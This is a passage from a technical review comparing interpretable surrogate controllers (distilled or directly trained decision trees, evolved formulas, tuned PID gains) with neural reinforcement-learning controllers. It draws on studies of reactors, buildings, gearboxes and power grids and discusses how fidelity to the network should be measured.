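Another approach trains the tree itself with gradients, as one would a network. This is difficult with ordinary tests, because moving a threshold from 3 to 3.1 K changes the action only between those two temperatures, so the return often doesn't show which way to move it. A *differentiable* tree replaces the test "*e* > 3" with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *e* passes 3 K, and blends the actions of both branches. Each test may also combine all the measurements. To make the tree readable, engineers have to convert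 it into a *crisp* one, in which each test uses one measurement and selects one branch.

Making the tree crisp after training can ruin its performance. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues trained a differentiable tree to keep a simulated car in its lane. Its average return fell from 470 to about −39,800 when they made it crisp. Their own method makes the tests crisp at every training step, so the tree needs no conversion at the end. It calculates the action with the crisp tree, but the gradient as if the tests were smooth.

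They also compared their trees with trees that DAgger had distilled from a network. The numbers are average returns over five training runs.

| Task | Distilled tree, fixed actions | Direct tree, fixed actions | Direct tree, linear leaves | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 777 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 185 | 192 | 258 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 395 | 374 | 459 | 478 |
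| Single-lane ring road | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,012 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

The fairest comparison is between the distilled and directly trained trees with fixed actions in their leaves, which had the same number of leaves on five of the six tasks. Each kind was better on three tasks, and the differences for the lunar lander and lane keeping are within the uncertainty. The directly trained trees did better when each leaf held a linear formula using two measurements. But the researchers did not distil a tree with linear leaves, so much of this advantage may come from the leaves rather than the training. The large network's low score on the multi-lane road is also weak evidence about networks in general, since its training runs varied widely and a smaller network averaged 1,240.

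### Evolving formulas on a learned model of the plant

Researchers at Siemens have used genetic programming to search for formulas without a teacher. The search resembles PySR's, but it scores each formula by its return instead of its agreement with a network. It works as follows:

1. Record how the plant responds to its existing controller and to safe, deliberate changes.
2. Train a neural network to predict the plant's next measurements from recent measurements and actions.
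3. Generate several hundred random formulas, and let each one control this learned model from many starting states.
4. Build a new generation by changing and recombining the formulas with the highest returns, and add some new random formulas.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the best formula of each length.

The only network involved is a model of the plant, which engineers no longer need once they have the formula. They also don't have to let an unfinished controller run the real plant. A formula may exploit errors in the model, but supporters argue that short formulas are less prone to this than networks with hundreds of parameters.

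Hein and colleagues tested eight methods on a simulated cart-pole, using the same 10,000 recorded steps for each. The table shows the average penalty for five of the methods (lower is better).

| Controller | On the learned model | On the simulated cart |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved formula | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Neural network trained on the same model | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Planning with the model at every step | 1.25 | 4.20 |
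| Classical linear controller | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Hand-tuned PID | 2.03 | 3.04 |

The planner clearly exploited the model's errors, since it was by far the best on the model and the worst of these five on the cart. But the network got only slightly worse than the formula, which is weak support for the claim that short formulas are more robust.

One evolved formula was 6.98·(angle) + 2·(angular velocity) + (position) + 0.94·(velocity), with a penalty of 2.73. It weights the angle about 3.5 times as much as the angular velocity, close to the ratio of 3.8 in the classical controller, although the search started without any control theory.

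The researchers also evolved a formula to control a physical cart with cheap, noisy sensors, using data from a person who drove the cart with a game pad. The first formula they tried balanced the pole. One of its terms divides by 0.65 plus an earlier angular velocity. An engineer can therefore see that the output would become extreme if that velocity came close to −0.65, a fault that would be very hard to find in a network's weights.

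### The Chylla-Haase reactor

Hein and Labisch (2021), in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, applied the method to the Chylla-Haase reactor, a standard problem in chemical engineering. The reactor is a stirred tank with a cooling jacket, in which a monomer turns into a polymer and gives off heat. The tank is first heated to a starting temperature, then monomer flows in until a set amount has reacted. A batch takes 10 to 40 minutes. Siemens provides a simulation of it as a template for its plant control system, SIMATIC PCS 7.

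In the template, a PID controller holds the temperature at a constant setpoint. It must heat and cool during a batch, and it can overshoot badly. Hein and Labisch kept this controller for safety and acceptance, and searched for a formula that adjusts its setpoint.

They recorded 100 simulated batches, changing the setpoint once in each to a value between 352 and 365 K. A recurrent network learned to predict the next 100 seconds from the previous 100. Each generation of the search had 500 formulas, which could use the four arithmetic operations, the measurements, and values from up to 50 seconds earlier. The search ran every formula for 100 seconds from 100 recorded states and penalized the squared temperature error. Because the penalty covered all 100 seconds, a formula that reached the target quickly but overshot it would score badly.

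After 100 generations, formulas with a complexity above about 10 were hardly better than shorter ones. Process experts helped choose one with a complexity of 9. Converted to kelvin and rearranged, it is

PID setpoint = *S* + (*S* − *T*) − (*T* − *T*₃₀) − 6.5,

where *S* is the target temperature, *T* the present temperature and *T*₃₀ the temperature 30 seconds ago. The program limits the result to between 352 and 365 K. The first bracket is the present error and the second is the recent change, so the formula adds proportional and derivative action on top of the PID loop. Suppose the target is 358 K and the reactor is at 354 K after warming by 4 K in the last 30 seconds. The formula gives 351.5 K, which the program raises to 352 K. The PID controller therefore receives a setpoint below the present temperature while the reactor is still 4 K too cold, and the overshoot is smaller.

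Hein and Labisch tested the formula on the original simulation at four target temperatures. It reduced the temperature deviation by 33.5 percent at 358 K, 37.7 percent at 362 K and 30.1 percent at 365 K. At 352 K the reduction was only 0.3 percent, because the formula could not lower the PID controller's setpoint below the target.

The formula is short enough for an engineer to find a limitation with a line of algebra. If the temperature stopped changing and the PID controller reached its setpoint, then *T* = 2*S* − *T* − 6.5, which puts the reactor about 3.2 K below its target, *S*. This offset did not spoil the test batches, presumably because the heat of reaction kept the temperature above the PID setpoint. A reactor in steady operation would need a different constant.

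The formula takes only a few lines in the control system's programming language, which the plant's engineers can read and change. For a real plant, they would have to add safety logic and a switch between manual and automatic control. The study shows that engineers can get a useful readable controller from process data without a neural teacher. It doesn't show how much performance they give up, because the only comparison was with the PID controller at a constant setpoint. A neural network or a better-tuned PID loop might have reduced the deviation further.

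### Formulas generated by a network

Deep symbolic policy, the method in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), uses a recurrent network to generate formulas one symbol at a time. Each formula controls the task for several runs, and training then makes the network more likely to generate formulas like those with the highest returns. The resulting formula works without the network. The search can need hundreds of times as many interactions with the task as ordinary reinforcement learning.

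With several actions, such as a coolant valve and a feed pump, there are again too many combinations of formulas to search, so the method needs a second network, a neural controller already trained on the task. The method searches for a formula for the first action while the neural controller sets the others. It then fixes this formula and moves on to the next action, until formulas have replaced the whole controller. Each formula is scored by the return, so it has to work alongside the network's actions but need not reproduce them. Most plants have several actuators, so for them this method is partly a form of distillation.

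### Training PID gains on the reward

The PID gains that Félix-Arredondo and colleagues fit by least squares can also be trained on the reward. In *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) treat the controller as a single-layer network. Three of its weights are the PID gains, and a fourth determines how quickly the controller recovers after a valve has reached its limit. During training, a separate deep network estimates Q, and its gradient shows how to change the gains. The deep network is then discarded, leaving only the PID controller.

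Training can start from the gains the plant already uses, so the controller works from the beginning. In a simulation, researchers updated the gains at every step, every tenth step or once per run, and all three schedules ended with similar gains. Updating at every step made the gains unstable early on, while updating once per run took longest to reach its best performance.

Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers*, tune the gains without a neural network. They make small random changes to the gains, compare the plant's whole response with a desired one, and move the gains in the direction that improves the match. When a simulated process became 30 percent more sensitive to the controller's output, this tuning kept the response close to the original. These methods produce the most familiar readable controllers,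 but those controllers have all the limits of a fixed PID loop.

### Networks that adjust PID gains

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, try to overcome these limits by letting a small network change the gains while the plant runs. At every step, the network reads the last three measurements and setpoints and outputs new gains, which two PID controllers use to calculate the actions. They tested this on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, where one loop uses the coolant temperature to control product concentration and the other uses the inlet flow to control volume.

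The baselines were a larger network trained to set the actions directly and a PID controller with tuned, fixed gains. The table shows the test rewards; values closer to zero are better.

| Test | Network alone | Network with PID | Fixed PID gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sequence of setpoints | −2.08 | −1.33 | −1.77 |
| Unmeasured change in the feed | −1.76 | −1.38 | Not reported |
| Very high product concentration | Not reported | −4.04 | −6.81 |

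The PID structure clearly helped the network, which no longer had to learn from scratch how to correct an error. The advantage over fixed gains was smaller, and Bloor and colleagues say it could come from how they tuned the fixed controller. In the last test, both controllers became unstable. At coolant temperatures above about 390 K, a second reaction consumes the product, so further heating lowers its concentration instead of raising it. The proportional gain then has to shrink or even change sign. After more training that included this region, the network learned to reduce the gain, and its reward rose to −2.07.

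Only part of this controller is readable. An operator can look up the current gains and work out the next action, but not why the network produced those gains or what they will be in a minute. Changing the gains also makes stability harder to guarantee. Lawrence and colleagues warn in both of their 2020 papers that a loop can become unstable when it switches between two controllers, even if each is stable on its own. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces this risk during training by returning to a set of known gains whenever performance falls below a limit.

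Engineers could make the gains predictable by replacing the network with a table of gains for each operating region, which is common in industry. But if they fitted the table to the network's choices, they would be distilling again and would have to check whether the table matches the network.

### Optimizing an operating recipe

A network is easier to follow if it makes fewer decisions. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* tests its design on a simulated industrial polymerization reactor. The recipe has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, such as the rate of feed increase, the temperature to hold, the gains of the outer temperature controller and the point at which a phase ends. A network sets these numbers one at a time and fixes all of a phase's settings before that phase begins, so an operator can read what the plant will do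 until the next phase and has time to object.

The study also trained 288 networks that control the reactor directly. Only 58 finished each of the 50 test batches within five hours, and the best one violated safety or quality constraints in 1.54 percent of states. The three recipe-setting networks violated no constraints in their test batches, and on average finished more than an hour earlier than a manually tuned recipe. A model predictive controller with an exact model of the plant was even faster.

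This is good evidence that a fixed structure makes learning easier and safer. It is less clear that the network has to stay in service, because the study did not try optimizing the 14 numbers once and then keeping them fixed. If that worked about as well, the plant could run on an ordinary recipe without an opaque part.

### Why some researchers would still start with a teacher

Those who prefer distillation reply that direct search is often too hard. In the cart-pole experiment by Bastani and colleagues, only the copied tree reached the full return. Vos and Verwer tried an earlier kind of differentiable tree on their 13 problems but left it out of their analysis because it did no better than a random controller. Networks find good behaviour more easily because small changes to their weights change their actions gradually. Most of the direct methods depend on networks for the same reason,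 whether to generate formulas, estimate Q or choose a tree's tests during training.

A teacher also provides much more information per run. If the cooled tank runs for 120 minutes, the network supplies the right valve setting for each of 120 states. A search that scores whole runs gets only one number from the same run, and has to try many other controllers to work out which settings were good. An engineer can also reuse the recorded settings to fit a tree, a formula and a PID controller in a few minutes, whereas each direct search needs its own simulator runs.

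Training a network first also shows what level of performance is possible. If a directly trained formula holds the tank within 2 K of its setpoint, an engineer without a benchmark cannot tell whether 0.5 K was achievable. OMDT provides a benchmark for small problems, but the Chylla-Haase study had none.

The head-to-head results favour direct training mainly when the controller has to be very small and the problem is small enough to search thoroughly. On larger problems, distillation can be faster and just as good, as the tic-tac-toe result and the trees with fixed actions show. Engineers can combine the two by tuning a distilled formula to increase the return, as Cyranka and colleagues did. This undoes some of the harm done by imitation, but the formula keeps the structure that was selected to match the network. In the pothole problem, retraining only the thresholds of a distilled tree might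 not make it use the slow lane.

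## How much control performance the surrogate loses

Surrogates usually match the network's performance on simple control problems, but on simulated robots with many joints, their return can be half the network's. In one study of a factory's energy supply, the surrogates did several times worse than the conventional controller that the network had beaten. Some surrogates outperform the network, as in the heating study by An and colleagues.

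How serious the loss looks depends on what the surrogate is compared with. Suppose a building uses 100 kWh a day under its existing rules, 80 under a network and 84 under a tree copied from the network. The tree uses only 5 percent more energy than the network, but it loses a fifth of the network's savings, because it saves 16 kWh instead of 20. An owner deciding whether the project was worthwhile needs to know the share of savings lost. Calculating it requires a baseline, which many studies don't report.

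### 40,000 surrogates on standard problems

The largest comparison is the 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues. They distilled existing networks for 16 standard problems, running the process about 40,000 times. The surrogates belong to 15 classes: linear laws, axis-aligned and oblique trees in five sizes each (4 to 128 nodes), and small neural networks in four sizes.

To compare problems with different rewards, they normalised each return:

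score = (surrogate − random controller) / (network − random controller).

A score of 0 means the surrogate does no better than random actions, and 1 means it does as well as the network. If random actions earn 20 points, the network 220 and the surrogate 170, the score is (170 − 20)/(220 − 20), or 0.75. PPO, DQN and SAC in the table are common learning algorithms.

| Problems | Inputs | Teacher | Surrogates | Typical score |
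|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classic control problems | 2 to 24 | PPO or DQN | 35,000 | About 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 4 simulated robots | 8 to 17 | SAC | 5,000 | About 0.3 or less |
| 4 Atari games | 20 to 452 | DQN | 400 | About 0.2 or less |

The low scores for robots and games understate what a good surrogate can do. They pool 4-node trees with 128-node trees, and they are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. An engineer would try several sizes and keep the best surrogate, which this average ignores. When Kohler and colleagues kept only the best surrogate of each type, some fairly simple ones reached the return the researchers had set as the threshold for success on Pong and the half-cheetah, but none did on Seaquest.

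Seaquest has 180 inputs, while Pong has 20 and the half-cheetah 17. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict how simple each surrogate would be from features of the problem. The number of inputs was the most useful feature for predicting how quickly a surrogate computes an action, with 81 percent of the total importance. It was also the most useful for predicting the surrogate's size, with 36 percent. These results are only suggestive, because there were just 16 problems and part of the link is automatic, since a linear law needs one multiplication per input. The model also was not trained to predict lost return.

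No class of surrogate was best on every task. Small networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari games. A small network offered the best balance of return and simplicity for landing a simulated spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong. This may be because Pong mostly requires comparing a few positions, which suits a tree's threshold tests, while landing requires combining height, speed and tilt. An engineer therefore has to try several classes of surrogate on the system to be controlled.

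Kohler and colleagues measured simplicity without human evaluators by translating every surrogate into plain Python, with each operation written out, and recording the time per decision and the size of the program in bytes. These measurements correspond to the two senses of simulatability, computing one action and reading the whole policy. Without the translation, surrogates of the same class got nearly the same measurements even when one had far more parameters than another, because optimised software hides the differences.

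Time and size can rank surrogates differently for simplicity. Trees are simpler than small networks when measured by time, but a network can be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. A plant manager who wants to minimise lost performance "for a given simplicity" therefore has to choose which measure to hold fixed.

### What large trees lose, and what pruning adds

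*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with much larger trees, of up to 1,024 leaves, so it better shows the loss when size is hardly a constraint. The table shows seven of its ten problems, and the input counts come from the benchmark by Kohler and colleagues.

| Problem | Inputs | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley (continuous force) | 2 | 94 | 94 |
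| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander (on-off engines) | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander (continuous thrust) | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44 percent of the return on the half-cheetah and 54 percent on the walking robot Walker2d. These two robots have the most inputs in the table, but they also have six joints to move at once, so the number of inputs may not be the main cause. The tree for the lander with on-off engines beat its network, but the network's unusually low return made it easier to beat. The study suggests that this network was overfitted.

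The quality of the teacher also explains an apparent conflict with VIPER, whose half-cheetah tree lost only 4 percent. The tree in the pruning study earned more reward than VIPER's tree and even VIPER's teacher network, but its percentage loss was much larger because its teacher was more than twice as good as VIPER's. The percentage lost is hard to interpret without knowing how well the teacher performs.

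The study then cut the trees down in three ways. One limits the depth and replaces everything below the limit with the most common action there. Another stops splitting a group of states once nearly all of them share the same action. The third method uses the tree's behaviour:

1. Run the tree and count how often it passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
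4. Keep the cut if the return has fallen by no more than a set amount and remains above a fixed floor. Otherwise, halve the batch and try again.
5. Repeat until every further cut would break these limits.

Measuring the return is necessary because a rarely visited node may handle a critical state. The third method did best on most of the problems.

On most problems, the return fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply once the tree became too small. The lunar lander with continuous thrust was less orderly:

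| Leaves | Tree's return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 31 | 168 | 64% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

The 32-leaf tree did better than one with 126 leaves and passed 200 points, the usual mark of success for this problem. That score is unreliable, because returns varied by 90 points or more from run to run, and trees with one leaf more or less had returns of 194 and 168. A tree chosen for having the best score among results this noisy will probably do worse in service than in the test. Fresh test runs of the chosen tree would give a fairer estimate.

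### A factory's heating and cooling

Studies of plants, vehicles and buildings, all done in simulation, give an even wider range of results. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, by Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues, reports the worst losses. They simulated a factory's energy supply with six units to control. A combined heat and power unit, a boiler and an immersion heater supply heat, a cooling tower and a compression chiller supply cooling, and a heat pump links the heating and cooling systems. Tanks store hot and cold water.

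The researchers first checked their method on the plant's conventional rule-based controller, whose rules they knew. They ran it for a simulated year, recorded its 10 inputs and its actions every three minutes, and fitted two copies to the record. One was a single tree for the whole plant, and the other was a set of six trees, one for each plant unit. The conventional controller's costs for the year were 31,648 units, and each copy's were about 32,000. The copies also matched the conventional controller in a different test year, and their branches corresponded to its actual rules.

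This stage also showed that a standard way of simplifying trees can fail on a plant. Cost-complexity pruning removes a branch if it improves the fit too little to justify its extra leaves. When Stobert and colleagues used it, the trees no longer reproduced when units switch on or off, probably because switching is rare in the data. A boiler that starts and stops twice a day changes state in only 4 of the day's 480 records, so a branch that gets those moments right adds less than 1 percentage point to the accuracy, even though these decisions matter most for running the plant. The researchers limited the depth of the trees instead.

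They then turned to the learned controller, a neural network with 22 inputs. Its costs in the training year were 25,322 units, 20 percent less than the conventional controller's. With depth limited to ten levels, a single tree had costs of 222,590 units and a set of six trees had costs of 264,538, roughly ten times the network's. Without a depth limit, the costs fell to about six times the network's, but the single tree grew to 39 levels.

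The researchers next fitted separate trees to each month because a whole year seemed too varied for one fit. The table's test-year totals are the sums of the published monthly costs.

| Controller | Training year, fitted to the year | Training year, fitted by month | Test year, fitted by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 25,322 | 25,158 | 31,129 |
| One unlimited tree | 159,775 | 58,882 | 267,287 |
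| Six unlimited trees | 147,891 | 31,966 | 219,012 |

With six trees per month, or 72 in all, the costs were identical to the network's in six of the twelve months of the training year. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tree without a depth limit can memorise nearly every recorded action. If it repeats those actions from the same starting point in the same simulated weather, the plant follows the same path and incurs the same costs. Even with this advantage, the trees' total cost over the training year was 31,966 units, slightly more than the conventional controller's, so the network's entire gain was lost.

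In the test year, the 72 trees cost seven times as much as the network, and they didn't come close to it in any month. Stobert and colleagues blame overfitting, which fits the results. All the training data came from the network's own runs, so the trees had no examples of how to recover from their own mistakes. The researchers did not try DAgger, which might have helped a lot. The study is strong evidence against plain behaviour cloning on a plant like this one, but it doesn't show that a good tree is impossible.

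Six trees, one for each action, generally did better than a single tree. Each leaf of a single tree sets all six actions, so a test that helps with the boiler may be useless for the chiller. Separate trees avoid this, but an engineer then has to read all six and work out how they interact.

### A gearbox, a heat pump and a power grid

The results are much better for a problem with only three inputs. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) distilled networks that choose the gear in a simulated car based on the car's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. They wanted a look-up table as the final product because carmakers already use such tables to choose gears, and the safety standard for automotive software makes no provision for neural networks.

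They trained 34 networks and copied each into trees of up to 20 levels. To make a look-up table from a tree, they collected the thresholds for each input, used them to divide the inputs into a grid, and filled each cell with the gear the tree selects there. A tree with two thresholds for car speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal gives (2 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 30 cells. Because the numbers of intervals multiply, the table grows much faster than the tree.

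On the driving cycle used for training, the trees' fuel economy settled close to the networks' once the trees had about nine levels. Some trees with only three levels also did well, but results varied more among small trees.

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Three-level tree | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing control logic | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree's fuel economy is 12 percent below the network's. It keeps only 27 percent of the network's improvement over the existing logic, but it has no speed faults, so it may have given up some fuel economy for better tracking. The researchers picked this tree because it was the smallest that beat the existing logic, so an average three-level tree would probably do worse. Their comparison of tree sizes leaves out trees with more than ten faults, which makes small trees look more reliable than they were.

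On other driving cycles, three-level trees had lower and less predictable fuel economy, while six-level trees behaved much like the networks. This is good evidence that a medium-sized tree can generalize to new conditions in a problem this small.

The 30-cell table also let the researchers spot an odd entry. With light pedal pressure at more than 39.5 km/h, the table selects eighth gear unless the engine exceeds 3,667 revolutions per minute, in which case it selects fifth. About four minutes into the test, the car shifted down to fifth while the network and the existing logic stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues point out that an engineer could change this cell to eighth gear and rerun the test, which could recover part of the loss with almost no effort, but they did not report such a test. Both the tree and the network also shifted gears very often, because the reward did not account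 for comfort or wear.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* covers another small problem, heating a simulated house. The teacher is a DQN that takes four inputs (the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature) and chooses among five power levels. Its reward penalises discomfort and electricity cost. The trees distilled from it had 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, and they controlled the house for 14 days that were excluded from training.

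One study's method grows a differentiable tree one test at a time, always splitting the leaf whose action preferences differ most from the network's. It then makes the tree crisp by keeping only the input with the largest weight in each test. With enough tests, these trees came close to the network's daily reward. The study does not compare them with an ordinary thermostat, so we can't tell how much of the network's benefit they kept.

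In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report a surrogate that clearly beat its teacher. Their controller relieves overloaded power lines by changing how lines, generators and loads connect at substations. The simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and the controller chooses from 219 possible actions. They trained a PPO network for 200,000 steps and distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves, using only states where at least one line exceeded 85 percent of its limit. They then ran 100 new scenarios of up to three weeks each.

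| Controller | Mean reward | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,821 | 3 |
| Network | 4,530 | 37 |
| 100-leaf tree | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree's reward was 23 percent higher than the network's, and a forest with more than 190,000 nodes did no better. The tree seems to have outperformed the network mainly because the network was only partly trained and still chose at random among its preferred actions, while the tree always picked one. Always taking the network's most likely action might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not test this. The task also needed few rules, since the network mostly chose two of the 219 actions and a single leaf of the tree covered about 90 percent of the training examples.

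This result shows that distillation can improve on a network that isn't fully trained, but it is little evidence of how much performance a surrogate would lose compared with a good network. Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, because human operators would act when lines overload. The average doesn't reveal at least one risky moment, when the tree briefly loaded a line to more than 120 percent of its limit.

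### Rules copied from model predictive control

Building engineers were approximating complicated controllers with simple rules well before deep reinforcement learning became popular. They usually approximated model predictive control (MPC), which needs more computing power than many buildings have. In most cases they measured only a small loss in control performance.

In 2012, Domahidi, Ullmann and colleagues, in *Learning Near-optimal Decision Rules for Energy Efficient Building Control*, built such rules from single threshold tests, each of which votes for or against an action. For example, one test might vote for cooling if the room is above 24 °C. The method fits one test at a time and then gives more weight to the examples that the test got wrong, so that the next test concentrates on them. If a test is wrong on a share ε of the weighted examples, its vote counts

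½ · ln((1 − ε)/ε).

A test that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a vote of 1.10, and one that is wrong 40 percent of the time has a vote of 0.20. The controller adds up the votes and acts if the total is positive.

The researchers recorded a simulated year of hourly decisions by the teacher, which used 126 measurements and forecasts. They fitted 200 rules and kept the 50 with the most weight. In six simulated buildings, the rules came close to MPC in energy use and comfort, and clearly outperformed a controller with expert-designed rules. One shared set of 50 rules worked about as well as separate sets for each building.

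However, the rules determined only whether to recover heat from exhaust air and whether to use a cooling tower. MPC still controlled everything else, such as the position of the blinds. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much performance the building would lose if simple rules replaced MPC completely.

In *Building Temperature Control by Simple MPC-like Feedback Laws Learned from Closed-Loop Data*, Klaučo, Drgoňa and colleagues (2014) replaced the whole controller of a simulated one-room building with an oblique tree. The tree had six leaves, with a linear law in each, and was fitted to five days of MPC data. Over a simulated month, it used 611 kWh, 3 percent more than the 592 kWh used by MPC. The difference arose mainly on hot days, when MPC saved cooling energy by letting the room warm up to the top of the comfort range.

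The small tree did so well partly because many MPC problems have an exact solution of the same form, a set of linear laws that each apply in their own region. The teacher was also simple, since it assumed the current weather would continue and used no forecasts. The study doesn't compare the tree with an ordinary thermostat, so the 3 percent could be a small or a large part of what MPC saves.

The clearest figures come from *Extracting interpretable building control rules from multi-objective model predictive control data sets* (2022). Its teacher was MPC that balanced goals such as energy, cost and comfort in detailed EnergyPlus models. The method selected consistent strategies from MPC's many solutions, grouped their daily temperature patterns, and trained a classifier to choose a pattern for each day. The best sets of rules kept 95 to 97 percent of the energy savings and 89 to 92 percent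 of the cost savings, with similar comfort and peak demand. Cost savings may have fallen more because they depend on using electricity at the right hour, which a fixed daily pattern can only do approximately.

### Why some surrogates lose more than others

The gearbox trees carried over to new driving cycles while the factory trees failed in a new year, probably because the gearbox data covered more of the possible states. Laflamme and colleagues sampled 100 values of each of their three inputs, which gave a million combinations and covered every state the car could reach. The same grid for the factory's 22 inputs would have 10⁴⁴ points, so Stobert and colleagues had to rely on recorded states. Those records came from good operation and contained few examples of bad situations.

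More inputs also make the fitting harder, because a tree is more likely to split on a threshold that fits the record by accident. Removing inputs can help. Stobert and colleagues found in early tests that a different selection of inputs reduced both the costs and the size of their trees. Domahidi and colleagues ranked their 126 inputs by the total weight of the votes that used them, and a handful stood out, including spare cooling capacity, current sunshine and forecasts for the next hour or two. The number of inputs that a good decision needs probably matters more than the number available.

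Formulas tend to blur a policy's abrupt switches, as in the cylinder experiment in *SINDy-RL*, while trees with fixed actions make its smooth adjustments jerky. The return doesn't always reflect the loss from jerky control, and it didn't for Al-Tamari and Kadour's chattering tree. An engineer controlling a real valve should count the valve's movements as well as measure the return.

Delays and storage make mistakes last longer. If a tree fails to fill the factory's hot-water tank at night, the shortage may not appear until morning, when the plant is in a state it would never have reached under the network's control. The surrogate then has to act without any relevant examples. In the DAgger guarantee, u is large because even the network could not correct the mistake within a few steps. Controlling a slow plant also requires inputs about the past or the future, such as recent actions or a weather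 forecast. A surrogate that lacks inputs the network uses will lose performance however many leaves it has.

A deeper tree helps only up to a point. For the gearbox, trees deeper than nine levels performed little better. For the factory, costs fell as the trees grew deeper, but even trees with no depth limit did badly. When extra depth no longer helps, the engineer should check the data, the inputs and the form of the surrogate for problems.

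Part of the measured loss may come from training the surrogate to copy the network, as in the pothole problem. *SPOT* (2025) uses the term *imitation gap* for the difference in performance between the best readable controller and one that copies the network. Retuning the surrogate's constants to increase the return can recover some of this loss, as it did for the pendulum formula of Cyranka and colleagues. Kohler, Stobert, Laflamme and their colleagues all fitted their surrogates to actions alone, so some of the losses they found may be avoidable. Retuning would be much harder for the factory, where the trees have up to 41 levels of thresholds and a simulated year has about 175,000 steps. The pendulum formula had only a few constants, and a run lasted 200 steps.

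## Whether close agreement with the network means the same plant behaviour

A surrogate can choose almost the same actions as its network and still make the plant behave differently. The size of the difference depends largely on where the two disagree, how strongly the plant reacts and whether one error leads to another. Conversely, a surrogate that often disagrees with the network can run the plant just as well.

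### How engineers measure fidelity

Engineers use four main measures, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching actions | Count the test states in which both controllers choose the same action | What each disagreement costs |
| Action error | Average the squared difference between the two actions | Where the errors occur, and whether they all push the plant the same way |
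| Value-weighted error | Average V(s) − Q(s,a) for the surrogate's actions | Anything the reward leaves out, and mistakes in the estimate of Q |
| Agreement on the surrogate's own trajectories | Run the surrogate, and compute the network's action in every state it reaches | Upsets that did not occur in those runs |

Papers often report action error as R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the network's actions. If those actions vary a lot, R² can be high even when the errors are sizeable. For the cooled tank, the line 50 + 4.9*e* has an R² of 0.97 for *e* between −10 and 10 K, but its typical error is 5.3 percentage points.

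Value-weighted error is the measure most closely linked to performance, because its sum over the surrogate's own runs equals the lost return. But a surrogate with a perfect return can still behave badly if the reward is incomplete. For example, the cart-pole tree of Bastani and colleagues never dropped the pole but was not stable.

The choice of test states also matters. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) measured the share of matching actions on an evenly spaced grid of states. For cart-pole, the grid included cart positions up to 2.4 units from the centre, although every run started within 0.05 units of it. Good controllers rarely visit most of these states, which may be why the scores did not track performance closely.

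Another test compared the two controllers' returns from many starting states. For the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, the difference in returns rose slightly as ordinary decision trees became deeper, even though the deeper trees drove better. The share of matching actions was a better guide to performance than the difference in returns.

### What 98 percent agreement allows

A controller that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, so a surrogate that agrees with its network 98 percent of the time disagrees about 29 times a day. These disagreements may do no harm if they are spread over quiet periods. But if upsets fill 2 percent of the day, or about 29 minutes, the surrogate could disagree with the network throughout every upset and still score 98 percent. Separate scores would then show 100 percent agreement during normal operation and 0 percent during upsets.

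A rule that ignores the measurements can also agree closely with the network. If the network runs a pump 98 percent of the time, the rule "always run the pump" agrees with it 98 percent of the time.

No single level of agreement separates good surrogates from bad ones. Dahlin and colleagues distilled a network that drives a simulated car around three tracks using camera images. Their decision trees matched the network's return only at a depth of 20, when they agreed with it on more than 99 percent of the test images. The team also tried kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. Well-tuned ones matched the network too, but badly tuned ones, which agreed with it on up to about 60 percent of the images, were practically useless.

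The power-grid controllers of Dmitruka and Freivalds performed well with much less agreement. Their tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states, and their random forest in only 63.3 percent, yet both outperformed the network by almost the same margin. One reason is that the network often rated several actions highly. The tree's choice was among the network's top three in 99.9 percent of states.

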